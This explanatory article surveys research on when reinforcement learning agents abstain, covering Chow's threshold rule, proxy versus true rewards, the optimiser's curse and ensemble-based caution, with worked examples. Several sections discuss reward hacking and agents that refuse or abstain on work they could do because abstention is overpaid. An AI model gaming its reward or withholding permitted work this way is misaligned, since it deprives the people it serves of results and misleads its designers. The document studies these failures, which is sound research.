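# How reinforcement learning agents learn to abstain under a misspecified reward

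## What do abstention and a proxy reward mean?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models (systems that generate text piece by piece) in this way. Often the agent can choose to leave the task undone, which is called abstention. A robot can stand still, a software agent can stop or ask a person for help, and a language model can reply "I don't know". Abstention is sometimes the right choice and sometimes a symptom of a badly designed score, but the behavior looks the same in both cases.

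Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained small language models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the four options. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned a fixed amount that varied between training runs. IBM's small Granite model never abstained on the test questions when that amount was −0.5, and abstained on all of them when it was 0.3. Before training and without the extra option, Granite had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. It started both runs with the same medical knowledge, so the difference in abstention came from the reward for "I don't know".

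### Rewards, values and proxies

In the standard description of such a problem, the agent is in some *state* at each moment and picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1 (notation from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). The *value* of an action in a state is the average return if the agent takes that action and then keeps to its policy. The agent can't observe that average directly, so it has to predict it from experience. This prediction is its *value estimate*.

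For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a reward only at the end, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that it will turn out correct. They then add an action that stops the writing and gives a fixed reward, and show that the best policy stops whenever the expected value of continuing is below that reward.

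All of this takes the reward as given, but in practice somebody has to write it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers can rarely capture a complex task in a formula, so it is safer to think of the reward in the training program as a stand-in for the objective. This stand-in is called the *proxy reward*, and the score that would express what the designer wants is the *true reward*.

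Skalse and colleagues illustrate the gap between the proxy and true rewards with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the training reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns one proxy point and cleaning only the other two rooms earns none, although the owner prefers the second outcome. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that almost every pair of rewards is hackable. If the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward is constant and so ranks no policy above another. *Reward hacking* occurs when training produces an agent that earns high proxy reward through behaviour that scores poorly under the true reward.

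A proxy reward that differs from the true reward does not always do damage. Karwowski and colleagues optimised policies for imperfect proxies in thousands of small artificial environments, and in 19.3% of their experiments the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised harder. That is common enough to worry about, but a wrong reward alone is weak evidence that any particular behaviour is a hack.

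*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model does not know, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in what the model is predicting. Suppose an agent has watched a coin land ten thousand times, half of them heads. It puts the chance of heads at 0.5, and more tosses will hardly change that. An agent that has never seen the coin may also say 0.5, but a hundred tosses could move its estimate to 0.9 or 0.1. Only the second agent's uncertainty is epistemic, but the two agents can't be told apart from the 0.5 alone.

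### When does abstaining pay?

Suppose that success earns +1, an error costs L, and abstaining earns a sure amount a, the *abstention reward*. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = (1 + L)p − L.

Acting beats abstaining when this exceeds a, which rearranges to

p > (a + L) / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. With L = 3 and a = 0, it is 0.75. An agent with p = 0.6 would score −0.6 on average by acting, so it should abstain and score 0 instead. With p = 0.9, it would average +0.6 by acting, so it should act.

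This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published a paper on character recognition in 1957 and one on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites both. The usual form, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states in general terms, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, 0 to a right one and c to declining. The classifier should then decline whenever its most likely label has a probability of at most 1 − c. The two versions are the same rule in different units, with c = (1 − a) / (1 + L).

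The agent can follow the rule without knowing p precisely, except near the threshold, where a small error can flip the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where once a classifier has established that a label's probability is above 0.8, it doesn't matter whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly, which nobody does in practice. This objection is fair, and it matters more for a learning agent than for a fixed classifier because the agent's estimates change while it learns when to abstain.

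Exam boards have long used the same arithmetic. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list several national exams that subtract marks for wrong answers, and they propose telling language models the threshold explicitly. If "I don't know" scores zero, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes confidence t the break-even point. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 0.9 needs 9. Most language-model tests have no penalty, so L = 0, a = 0 and the threshold is zero. Any guess with a chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining.

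One can also use the formula to find the penalty at which a model of known accuracy should start abstaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) adds the penalty L to every reward, which doesn't change which choice is better. Abstaining then gives a reward of L for certain, and answering gives 1 + L with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are equal when L = p / (1 − p). The paper's starting model was right on 70.1% of the grade-school maths problems it answered, so its break-even penalty is about 2.3.

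Suppose the true reward has L = 3 and a = 0, but the designer gets a number wrong and trains the agent on a different reward.

| Reward in training | L | a | Threshold | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | abstain | act |
| Errors underpriced | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | act | act |
| Abstention overpaid | 3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | abstain | abstain |

This is the simplest form of reward misspecification. When the proxy penalises errors too lightly, the agent acts at p = 0.6 and averages +0.2 proxy points, while the designer averages −0.6. When the proxy rewards abstention too much, the agent abstains at p = 0.9 and collects 0.8, while the designer loses the average of 0.6 that the agent could have earned by acting. In both rows the agent follows Chow's rule perfectly. Reasoning models are also ordinarily trained with too small a penalty for errors. Damani, Puri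 and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a reward for correctness alone does not penalise guessing, and that training on it often makes a model's confidence less reliable and its wrong answers more frequent on other kinds of problem.

Whether an agent is reward *hacking* when it abstains too often because the proxy over-rewards abstention depends on what it is compared with. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares it with a base policy, such as the way people already do the task, and counts a policy optimised for the proxy as hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. Suppose that half of the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5, and that the true reward has L = 3 and a = 0. A base policy that answers everything averages −0.2 per question, always abstaining averages 0, and following the threshold averages +0.3. By that definition, always abstaining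 is not hacking because it improves on the base policy, even though the agent has stopped answering questions that it gets right nine times in ten. For abstention, it seems better to compare the agent's true reward with what it could have achieved as well as with the base policy's.

With L = 1, the formula gives thresholds of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.65 for the four abstention rewards that Jha and colleagues tried on Granite (−0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.3). Granite abstained on 0%, 7%, 78% and 100% of the test questions, respectively. The 0% makes sense, since blind guessing among four options already succeeds a quarter of the time. The 100% is harder to explain, because answering probably still had a higher expected reward than abstaining on some questions at a threshold of 0.65. In the run with a threshold of 0.5, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right.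 The test set held only about 100 questions, so this is weak evidence, but the threshold seems to predict the direction of the change in abstention better than its size.

### How training changes the policy

Chow's rule describes what an ideal agent would do with a given reward, but a real agent learns its behaviour through a training procedure. Most of the relevant procedures are *policy-gradient* methods. The agent samples actions from its current policy, and the procedure adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that earn more reward than some baseline become more probable and the others less so. The agent doesn't need to compute p or compare it with a threshold. If abstentions earn more reward than the baseline, abstaining becomes more frequent.

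The most common version for reasoning models is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which first appeared in the 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath model, according to *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If L = 3 and a = 0 again, and a group of eight contains three right answers, two wrong answers and three abstentions, the rewards add up to −3 and the average is −0.375. Each abstention is 0.375 above the average, so it becomes more probable. The right answers also become more probable, but the wrong answers are so far below the average that the five answers' differences from it add up to −1.125, compared with +1.125 for the abstentions. The update therefore favors abstaining overall, as Chow's rule recommends at a success rate of three in five. Standard GRPO also divides by the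 spread of rewards in the group, which moves the threshold, as Bottman and Oblomkov note.

Two features of GRPO matter for abstention. First, it has no separate value estimate for a researcher to inspect. Older methods train a second network to predict reward, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Whatever the model has learned about its own chances is therefore somewhere inside the policy. Second, a group of responses that all earn the same reward produces almost no update. If all eight responses in a group are abstentions, the model learns almost nothing from them, even if it could have answered the question.

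Many training runs add a *KL anchor*, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of the starting model. It is meant to keep the model from losing its general abilities as it is trained to increase reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty. The anchor is optional, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* omits it for simplicity and to save memory. When the designer adds a special halting action for abstention, the penalty becomes undefined because the starting model gives that action a probability of zero. Davidov and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the penalty over ordinary text only.

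The reward can come from a program or from people. A program can compare a final answer with a reference solution or run tests on computer code, and researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov class "I don't know" among the verdicts that receive a reward without being checked. The program can confirm that an answer is right, but it can't confirm that a model that abstained was unable to answer, so a model that could have answered gets the same reward for abstaining as one that couldn't.

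In *human feedback training* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the predicted judgement serves as the reward. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes policy-gradient training with a KL anchor as the standard configuration of RLHF. The learned reward is a proxy, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that it may be accurate on the outputs people judged but wrong on those the model moves toward in training. Human feedback is also commonly used to teach models to turn down harmful requests. In such a *refusal*, the model abstains because the request breaks a rule, regardless of how likely the model is to carry it out successfully.

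### Why might an agent do nothing?

An agent leaves a question blank. Take the true reward to be L = 3 and a = 0, as before.

The agent may have a *low expected value* for answering. It has tried many questions of this kind and succeeds 60% of the time, and at that rate answering loses points on average. More data would only confirm the 60% estimate.

An agent may also abstain because of *uncertainty about value*. For example, its best estimate might be 0.9, well above the threshold, but rest on only a handful of attempts, so the true value could be as low as 0.5. An agent that acts on its best estimate would answer, while one that acts on a cautious lower bound, a policy known as pessimism, would abstain. This uncertainty is epistemic, so more experience could remove it and end the abstention.

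The agent may also abstain because it was trained with *a reward for inaction*, such as the 0.8 in the table, even though it succeeds 90% of the time and has ample evidence of that. This reward can be implicit. If errors lose points and success gains none, an agent gets the best possible score by doing nothing.

A positive abstention reward can be correct. Davidov and colleagues treat it as the value of the fallback, which may be a human expert or a stronger model that takes over the question. If the expert is worth 0.3 points, then the true reward should include 0.3 for abstaining, and the higher threshold is correct. Rewarding inaction is objectionable only when the reward exceeds what the inaction is worth to the designer, and nobody can establish that without saying what the true reward is.

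For each agent discussed below, counting abstentions cannot show which of the three causes is at work, because all three produce the same behavior. An experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others fixed. If the agent abstains more when the abstention reward goes up and its knowledge stays the same, the reward caused the increase. If the agent begins to act after more experience of the same situations, while its average success there stays the same, uncertainty was holding it back. If it still abstains with ample data and a correct reward, the remaining explanation is that it is not good enough at the task, in which case the designer should want it to abstain.

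## Does an ordinary reward maximiser decline to act when its value estimates are uncertain?

An ordinary reward maximiser does not take uncertainty into account when it chooses whether to act. It keeps one value estimate for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, which practitioners call acting *greedily*. It treats an estimate of 0.4 based on four attempts the same as one based on ten thousand, and will choose either over a certain reward of 0.25.

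Ignoring uncertainty is reasonable for an agent that cares only about average reward. A gamble with a true average of 0.4 is better than a certain 0.25, however widely its outcomes vary, so the agent needs only accurate averages. But its estimates contain errors, and the direction of those errors determines whether it acts too often or too rarely. Picking the largest of many noisy estimates pushes the agent toward acting. However, neural networks often predict roughly average values on inputs unlike their training data, which can push the agent toward abstaining.

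### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent can abstain for a sure 0.25 or choose among ten risky actions, each truly worth 0.1. It should abstain. But it estimates the ten values from limited experience, so suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the largest estimate averages 0.1 + 1.54 × 0.2, or about 0.41. The agent therefore usually acts, expecting about 0.41, and gets 0.1 on average.

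One estimate stays below 0.25 with probability 0.77, and all ten do so with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.08. The agent therefore acts 92% of the time. With a single risky action it would act only 23% of the time, so much of the damage comes from having many options to be wrong about. The amount of noise matters just as much:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Average of the largest estimate | How often the agent acts |
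|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 99% |

The right frequency is zero in every row. More uncertainty makes this agent bolder.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. In its example, which the article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are each truly worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate then averages 0.85. With thirty options it averages around 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

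If all the options are equally noisy, the one with the largest estimate is still the best bet, even though the optimizer's curse inflates what the agent expects from it. Abstention differs from the other options because its value is known exactly. A comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that picking the largest estimate can lead to predictably wrong choices when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A choice between a sure payment and ten noisy gambles is an extreme case of this.

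The remedy is to pull each estimate toward what such actions are usually worth, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the agent knows from other tasks that risky actions are worth 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across actions. An estimate with noise of 0.2 then gets a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so the 0.41 becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.31, or about 0.16, and the agent abstains. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment of this kind, and a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that a similar article from a year later also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The agent still acts on its best estimate, not a pessimistic one, but it needs to know how noisy its estimates are, which an ordinary agent doesn't track.

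### How the error spreads, and what corrects it

In tasks with several steps, an inflated estimate can also distort earlier decisions. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, updates the value of an action toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and the second term is the discounted largest estimate in the next state s′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as maximisation selecting the optimistic error and *bootstrapping* (learning estimates from other estimates) propagating it.

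Suppose that one step before the ten-action choice, the agent could stop for 0.3, with no discounting. Continuing is worth at most 0.25, so it should stop. Q-learning passes back about 0.41 on average, so the agent tends to continue and then usually takes a gamble worth 0.1. Double Q-learning is meant to reduce this overestimation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes how one set of weights selects the next action and a second set evaluates it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second values the chosen gamble at 0.1 on average, and the amount passed back falls to about 0.11. The agent would then stop for 0.3, but if it did reach the ten-action choice, the first set would still select a gamble 92% of the time.

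Whether these errors last depends on whether the agent can try the action it rates highest. An online agent that overrates a gamble takes it, receives less reward than estimated and lowers the estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that this correction is missing in *offline* learning, where the agent trains on a fixed record of past behaviour. In that setting, *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that even errors that average zero are enough to inflate the highest estimate, and that repeated updates can eventually make the estimates explode.

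Online learning can create the opposite bias, against gambles. An agent that underrates a gamble stops taking it, so it rarely gets the data that would raise the estimate. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, a rule that usually takes the action with the best average so far but sometimes picks one at random. In one example, one lever always gives 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. After bad luck, the risky lever's average is negative and the agent tries it only during its increasingly rare random picks, so the average can stay negative for a long time. After good luck, the agent keeps pulling the risky lever, and its average soon drifts back down. They prove that the probability of choosing the sure lever tends to 1, provided that random exploration fades slowly enough. The agent can also favour the sure lever for a while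 when the risky one has the higher expected reward.

This agent does not represent uncertainty, but it does lack data. If an experimenter made it pull the risky lever many more times, its estimate would recover. Giving an agent more experience can therefore show that it avoided an action because it lacked data, but not that its decision accounted for uncertainty. Haupt and Narayanan also show that adding a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions removes the bias. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports slight risk aversion in a trained agent that was supposed to be risk-neutral, but that agent learned in a different way, and its aversion may have had a different cause.

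### Falling back to a constant

So far the errors have been independent from one action to the next. But a neural network computes all its estimates from the same internal features, so an unfamiliar input can shift them together. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the estimates tend to move toward the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would minimise average training error if the network couldn't see its input. For a network that predicts rewards under squared error, this is each action's average reward in the training data.

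The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar versions included blurred faces, sketches of everyday objects and skin photographs from other countries. Unfamiliarity was measured by how easily a separate model, trained for the purpose, could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could, the closer the main network's predictions usually came to the constant. This held for three training objectives and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The review test is weaker than the others because it included only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is often less confident on those anyway.

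Their explanation starts with the network's layers, each of which multiplies incoming features by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training leaves the weights responsive to a fairly small set of feature patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until mostly the biases are left, which are the same for every input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero near the end of a network, the remaining output closely matched the best constant. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that features outside a very narrow set of directions produce small outputs.

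To test how this affects decisions, they gave networks a choice between classifying an image and abstaining. A correct class earned 1, a wrong class lost 4 and abstaining earned 0, so classifying was the better choice only when the probability of being correct exceeded 0.8. One network learned to predict the reward of every option, and the agent chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten classes, always picking the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the constant solution is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. The agent abstained increasingly often as they added noise to the images, and the pattern held on all four datasets they tried. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, and it earned much less than the reward predictor on unfamiliar images, though about the same on familiar ones. That classifier is a weak baseline, since abstaining was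 never the correct label in its training. A more informative comparison is with an idealised agent that applied the best threshold to probabilities calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves, and the reward predictor came fairly close to it.

In the ten-action task, suppose each risky action averaged 0.1 over the training data. In a sufficiently unfamiliar state, all ten estimates would fall back to about 0.1. The greedy agent would then take the sure 0.25, which would look cautious even though the agent has no measure of uncertainty.

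The fallback depends on the proxy rewards in the training data. If the designer forgot the penalty for wrong classes, the constant for each class would be 0.1, against 0 for abstaining, and the agent would guess on every unfamiliar image. The fallback also depends on how the data was collected. The value of −3.5 applies when the classes in the data were chosen without regard to the image. If the data came from a skilled labeller who was right nine times in ten, the average reward for picking a class would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so an agent trained on that data would fall back to acting even if the reward were correct.

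### Where the fallback fails

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Handwritten digits altered to fool a classifier moved its predictions further from the constant. When a network that estimated people's ages from photographs was shown blurred faces, its predictions moved toward the constant as expected, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A value network could fail in the same way if something in an unfamiliar scene resembled a sign of high reward.

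Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe a broader limit. They trained small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) continues in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9 to the right. Another common type of network returned about 1,100 at both 200 and −200, where the true value is 40,000. These predictions are badly wrong but nowhere near a constant. Rocha and colleagues accept the results of Kang and colleagues and distinguish two cases: predictions diverge in networks with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no layers that normalise the internal signals, and settle toward a constant in networks with many inputs or with bounded outputs or signals. High-dimensional input seems to matter more than bounds or normalisation, because the reward-predicting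 networks of Kang and colleagues had unlimited outputs and still settled toward a constant, and their internal signals followed similar trends with and without normalisation.

A robot that estimates value from a few joint angles may therefore behave quite differently from one that uses a camera. If the joint-angle robot's estimates of the value of acting are rising at the edge of the data, they may keep rising beyond it.

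A newer theoretical result supports the constant in one setting, networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that these networks give every sufficiently distant input the same prediction, assuming that their attention, the mechanism that weighs the examples in the table, becomes almost uniform for such inputs. The proof doesn't show that this shared prediction is the best constant, and a different constant could favour acting.

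The hypothesis had to change for language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B, which had already learned a great deal in pretraining. On unfamiliar questions, it moved toward the best blind response to the *unfamiliar* training examples rather than to the whole training set. One set of runs used reinforcement learning on four-option questions, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess averaged −1.75. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained more when abstaining scored 0. The model learned a policy with no separate value estimate for each answer, so the result extends the idea of a fallback beyond greedy choice. It also means that the default depends on how acting was rewarded on the training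 examples that were unfamiliar to the model, not on the average over the whole training set.

### Which effect is stronger?

The table of noise levels above can be used to combine the two predictions. As a rough model, suppose that an unfamiliar input moves every estimate some fraction of the way toward the training average of 0.1. If the estimates start with noise of 0.2 and move halfway, the remaining noise is 0.1 and the agent still acts half the time. If they move three quarters of the way, the noise is 0.05 and the agent acts about 1% of the time. The estimates therefore have to move most of the way to the average before this overcomes the selection effect, and a mildly unfamiliar input could leave the agent acting almost as often as before. This movement resembles the Bayesian correction, but its size depends on how the network's features respond to the input, not on any estimate of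 the network's own error.

The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the situation or the action is new. Kang and colleagues changed the images and kept the list of actions fixed, so the estimates for all the classes could fall together. In much of offline reinforcement learning, the state is familiar but the agent can consider actions that nobody took there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. The agent compares well-supported estimates with unsupported ones, and a single unsupported estimate that is too high can make it choose the wrong action. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this for actions that vary continuously, such as motor forces. The recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size, but the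 actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, which gives no sign that the agent became more cautious.

The outcome is harder to predict when the situation is new but the actions are familiar. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning and multi-step problems to future work, so their decision experiment supports a claim only about one-step choices with a reward for every option. In a digit-image experiment described in the next section, a greedy agent took the sure option less than 2% of the time on unfamiliar images. It seems safest to assume that the fallback sometimes produces abstention, but to expect the optimiser's curse by default when an agent chooses among many poorly known actions.

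### Caution near a catastrophe

Some greedy agents are cautious for a reason unrelated to poor estimates. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied an agent whose position is a whole number, such as a bank balance, and whose run ends in catastrophe if the number falls to zero. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble. It is risk-neutral and maximises expected discounted reward.

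In one version, the safe action adds 1, while the gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would always take it. The best policy instead takes the safe action in the 30 positions nearest to zero. A loss there brings a penalty of 100 and, more importantly, ends all future gains. A few safe steps bring the agent to a position where it can lose once and still continue.

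The pattern reverses when every action loses on average. In another version, the safe action subtracts 16 per step, and the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest to zero, because the safe action would ruin it immediately, while a win postpones ruin and discounting makes later ruin count for less. In all 69 declining environments that Chen tested, the best policy gambled in the positions closest to catastrophe. An agent that has long looked careful can therefore turn reckless with no change in its reward or knowledge, because it has reached a position where the safe action would ruin it.

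The safe action is still an action, so this is abstention only by analogy, as when a trading program keeps its money in cash. The caution comes from known risk. Chen calculated the best policies from exact probabilities, then trained a Q-learning agent that did not know them. After 500,000 runs, it had learned the same safe zone and the same last-ditch gambles. Its value estimates started out high and it chose at random half the time, so a few early losses alone are unlikely to explain why it avoided the gamble. The agent would be bolder if it were further from zero, but more experience would not make it bolder near the boundary.

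## What makes an agent choose the cautious action for itself?

To be cautious about unfamiliar situations, an agent needs a measure of its own uncertainty and an objective in which that uncertainty counts against acting. An ordinary reward maximiser has neither. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) built an agent with both to test whether it would find the cautious action when nothing in its training marked that action as safe. The revised journal version (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) has the same main results and adds tests that vary the reward for asking for help.

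The first task is the digit-image experiment mentioned in the previous section. The agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. The agent sees only the numbers of the actions, not their meanings. It trains on 60,000 digits and then sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which it gets no reward and no further training. No digit is correct for these pictures, so asking for help is the sensible choice. A greedy agent with a single reward-predicting network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures, because it names a digit whenever its reward estimate for any digit exceeds 0.25.

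Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as aversion to epistemic uncertainty, not to randomness. In this task, the picture and the action completely determine the reward, so an agent averse only to randomness would act like the greedy one.

### Training against the worst predictions

The first of the method's two stages trains 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward of every action. They learn from the same digits, but start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Their predictions are nearly the same on familiar digits, but given an image of a boot, one network might predict a reward for "seven" and another for "two". Together the networks form an *ensemble*, which the method treats as a rough probability distribution over the reward functions that fit the training data.

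The second stage computes a policy for the unfamiliar pictures by *k-of-N* training, which Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling introduced in 2012. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate what the current policy would earn if each network's predictions were true.
3. Keep the k networks under which the policy earns least, and average their predictions.
4. Shift the policy toward the actions that would have earned more under that average.

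The experiment ran for 100 rounds with N up to 20, so it needed 2,000 networks. The ratio of k to N sets the level of caution. With 10-of-10, the policy trains against the average of all the networks drawn, so disagreement among them doesn't count against an action. With 1-of-20, it trains against only the worst network in each draw.

As a simplified example, suppose that a share q of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling the boot a "seven", the rest predict 0, and no network predicts a reward for any other digit. Under 10-of-10 training, "seven" is worth q on average, so the agent answers if q is above 0.25. Under 1-of-20 training, "seven" is worth 0 if even one of the twenty networks predicts 0. Its average worth is therefore q²⁰, which exceeds 0.25 only if q is above 0.93.

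| Training | Share of networks that must predict a reward before the agent answers |
|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 25% |
| 5-of-10 | 60% |
| 1-of-10 | 87% |
| 1-of-20 | 93% |

### Why the networks agree about asking for help

This only leads to the help action if the networks' predictions differ for the digit actions but match for help. If they also differed for help, the worst network in a draw could predict a low reward for help too. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute the matching predictions to how a network computes them. Its last layer multiplies features of the picture by learned weights and adds a fixed number, the bias. Help always earned 0.25, so the network can predict its reward without the features. If training favours small weights, as is common, the weights for help shrink toward zero and the bias settles at 0.25. Every network then predicts 0.25 for help on any picture. Predictions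 for the digit actions do depend on the features, and networks with different weights respond differently to unfamiliar features.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. In the journal version, the usual explicit penalty on large weights is zero, so any preference for small weights must have come from another part of training.

An experiment with less data shows that the networks have to learn that help is reliable. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, so that one example was no longer enough to establish the value of help, and trained on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1% of the data, training against worse networks did not make the agent ask for help more often on unfamiliar pictures. With 10%, it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. More data can therefore make an agent *more* likely to abstain if the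 agent learns from the data what abstaining is worth. This is compatible with the test proposed earlier, in which an agent that abstains because it is uncertain starts to act once it has more experience. That test requires experience of the unfamiliar situation itself, whereas the extra data here contained only digits.

### How often the agent asked for help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the policies on unfamiliar pictures in two ways. In one, they treated each picture as a separate problem and chose the k worst networks for that picture. In the other, they trained one policy on all the pictures together and chose the networks that were worst on average.

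| Agent | Help on clothing | Help on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, all pictures together | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, each picture alone | 89% | 68% |

The two versions of the 1-of-20 agent differ so much because the worst network over thousands of pictures may not be the worst for a particular boot. Its prediction for that boot may differ little from a randomly drawn network's. In the simplified example, the required agreement would fall from 93% back toward 25%. The 89% therefore depends on treating each picture as if it were the only decision that mattered. That makes sense for a single critical choice, but less so for many small ones, whose gains and losses average out.

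When the 1-of-20 agent did answer on a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as o, s or z. (One passage in the journal version's appendix reverses this, but the frequencies for individual letters support the main text.) The pattern is reasonable because an agent that has seen only digits has good grounds for reading an "o" as a zero.

Caution hurt performance only slightly on familiar digits. With each picture treated alone, the 1-of-20 agent was right on 96.9% of pictures, compared with 99.4% for the 10-of-10 agent. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 2.8% according to the results table, but on less than 2% according to the paper's text.

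These agents used the same ensemble and the same payment for help, so the difference between 10-of-10 and 1-of-20 comes from how they treat uncertainty. This is direct evidence that aversion to uncertainty can cause abstention. But the payment mattered too. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues lowered it to 0.1, the cautious agents asked for help less often on unfamiliar pictures, and when they raised it to 0.5, they asked almost every time. The 1-of-20 agent also changed its behaviour on familiar digits:

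| Payment for help | Asked for help | Right answers, of all digits | Right answers, of those it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | about 100% |

The last column follows from the two before it. A higher reward for abstaining raised accuracy but reduced coverage, as it would under Chow's rule. Even when an agent is designed to respond to uncertainty, uncertainty alone can't explain how often it abstains.

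### When the cautious action is harder to find

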